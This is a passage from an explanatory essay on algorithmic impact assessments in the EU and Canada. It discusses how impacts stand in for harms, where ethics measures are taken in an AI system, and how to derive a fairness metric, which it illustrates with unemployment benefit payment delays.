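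The 2026 changes also aim to reduce paperwork. The amended article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template for the questionnaire, including an automated tool. Deployers may also refer to or copy relevant parts of the data protection assessment that EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This avoids duplicate work, but a hurried official might reuse a document mostly about data security and overlook other harms, such as what happens to a family whose benefit arrives late.

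Because the duty has not started, nobody can yet judge how well deployers comply, but the European design avoids Canada's arbitrary cut-offs. Canada's tool is easier to act on, while Europe's is more flexible. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argue that it is hard to achieve both qualities because engineers tend to define social problems too narrowly and social scientists' frameworks can be too vague to act on. They want impact assessments that are broad and flexible but still practical. An authority that receives thousands of European descriptions will have no quick way to find the most worrying ones. A rough score could help it decide which to read first, much as compute thresholds pick out general-purpose models for closer scrutiny.

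### When an impact stands in for a harm

Both designs depend on what counts as an impact. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that an impact is a proxy for harm, one that organisations have agreed to measure and act on. They compare algorithms with building projects, for which an environmental assessment might estimate

$$\text{impact} = \text{pollution with the project} - \text{pollution without it}$$

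The formula includes none of the harms that pollution causes: illness, inedible crops and rivers that people no longer enjoy. To connect pollution with harm, a chemist has to trace the poison through the groundwater, a doctor has to know what it does to the body, and a psychologist has to know how it affects children's learning. Metcalf and colleagues point out that regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural effects.

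Metcalf and colleagues' main example from technology is Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018 the company had a consulting firm assess its effects on human rights there, after critics accused it of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The assessment followed the standard international list of rights. One impact it identified, on the right to security, was that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. Facebook did remove accounts linked to the military after the assessment and public pressure, so the assessment may have done some good. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, it mentioned genocide only twice and the refugee crisis not at all.

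Metcalf and colleagues say that accountability requires a forum, meaning someone who can question the assessment and demand changes. Facebook commissioned its own assessment and decided how to respond. Organisations that judge themselves in this way can gradually redefine the rules to suit themselves. Canadian departments also fill in their own answers, although the Secretariat oversees compliance and the public can read the results. In Europe, national bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when their work requires them. These bodies will act as a real forum only if they have the staff to read the assessments.

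The people affected may also disagree with the assessors about which impacts matter. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, by Watkins, Moss and colleagues, calls the choice of impacts an ethical one because it puts some communities and concerns ahead of others. Amsterdam completed a human rights impact assessment for Smart Check, its welfare fraud model, and welfare recipients still thought the city should not screen applicants that way. Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to involve affected communities and keep the impacts they measure as close as possible to the harms.

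### Where researchers take their measurements

*Measuring What Matters* collected 791 ethics measures from 257 computing papers and recorded which part or parts of an AI system each one examined. It found that most of the measures were far from where people experience harm.

| Part of the system | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| The model | 57.3% |
| Its output | 42.6% |
| How users interact with the output | 25.4% |
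| The data or input | 16.2% |

The review distinguishes a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm that people experience. One measure, for example, counts how often a language model completes a sentence with offensive words. Offensive output is a hazard, and the count does not show who read the words or how they were affected. The reviewers found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users later experienced. Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

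The measures may still be related to harm. Papers that introduce a new measure seldom follow people for months afterwards, and the review covered only computing research, up to early 2024. But an official who uses one of these measures in an impact assessment usually cannot rely on the original paper for evidence that a better score means less harm. Only a few papers, on energy and emissions, discussed using their measures for long-term monitoring. That is a serious gap for public services, where harms such as debt can build up slowly.

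### Two steps from a value to a number

In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) offer a way to choose a metric and defend the choice. They distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from a conception, which is a particular interpretation of that concept.

1. **From concept to conception.** The assessor asks why it is valuable to have the concept in this setting, then chooses the interpretation that best serves that purpose.
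2. **From conception to metric.** The assessor works out what the chosen interpretation makes important, breaks it into things people can measure, and justifies including each one and the weight it gets.

Insurance shows how much the first step matters. Suppose a car insurer pays out an average of €400 a year per person in one group and €600 in another group of the same size. If fairness means sharing all risks equally, everyone should pay €500. If it means sharing costs only among people who face similar risks, each person should pay their own group's average. Equal prices are therefore fair only under the first conception. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that health insurance often follows the first conception and car insurance the second.

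One example, about bank loans, starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. In simulations, equalising approval rates can hurt a disadvantaged group, because the bank then gives more people in that group loans they cannot repay. On this view, it is therefore better to equalise false positive rates, where a false positive is a loan that the borrower later fails to repay. In medical diagnosis, missed cases may matter more than false positives.

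The second step is more convincing than the first. The loan example adopts Rawls's view because that view is influential, but does not defend it, so someone who rejects the view need not accept the metric. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that choosing between conceptions will remain difficult. They recommend stating which conception an assessment uses and why.

### Applying the steps to unemployment benefit

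Suppose a government department plans to use software that automatically pays simple claims for unemployment benefit and sends the rest to an officer. The department wants the process to be fair to seasonal workers, whose employment records are often complicated.

Unemployment benefits exist so that people who lose their jobs can still pay for food and rent. For that purpose, fairness should mean that nobody entitled to the benefit goes without it for a long time because of an unusual work history. This is a better conception than giving every group the same average service, because a missed rent payment matters much more than a few days' difference in the average wait.

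In the second step, the department turns this into a metric, the share of eligible claimants in each group who are still unpaid after 28 days. It chooses 28 days because many people pay rent monthly. In a trial with 1,000 eligible claimants in each group, every office worker waits 14 days. Among the seasonal workers, 900 wait 10 days and 100 wait 50 days.

| | Office workers | Seasonal workers |
|---|---|---|
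| Average wait | 14 days | 14 days |
| Unpaid after 28 days | 0% | 10% |

Judged by the average wait, the software would appear to treat both groups equally. The second metric shows that 100 people may be unable to pay their rent.

The department could respond by paying everyone provisionally after 28 days. Suppose this would help those 100 people but also pay 25 people who turn out not to qualify and then have to return the money. The metric would fall to zero, but 25 people would be in debt. The department could write off the debts at public expense, or hire more officers instead. The numbers make the options easier to compare, but someone still has to judge how bad a debt is compared with weeks without income, and claimants know more about that than the software team does.

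The metric also doesn't count eligible people whose claims the department wrongly refuses or those who give up. The department could add the share of refusals that officials overturn on appeal and ask advice centres about people who never appealed.

In Canada's assessment, a risk of long waits would add points to a total that also reflects dozens of other answers. Under Article 27, the department could describe the risk to seasonal workers, give the 10% figure and commit to a response, such as sending all seasonal workers' claims to officers if more than 2% go unpaid for 28 days. If it also explained why it chose 28 days, a claimant who pays rent weekly could object that this is too long.
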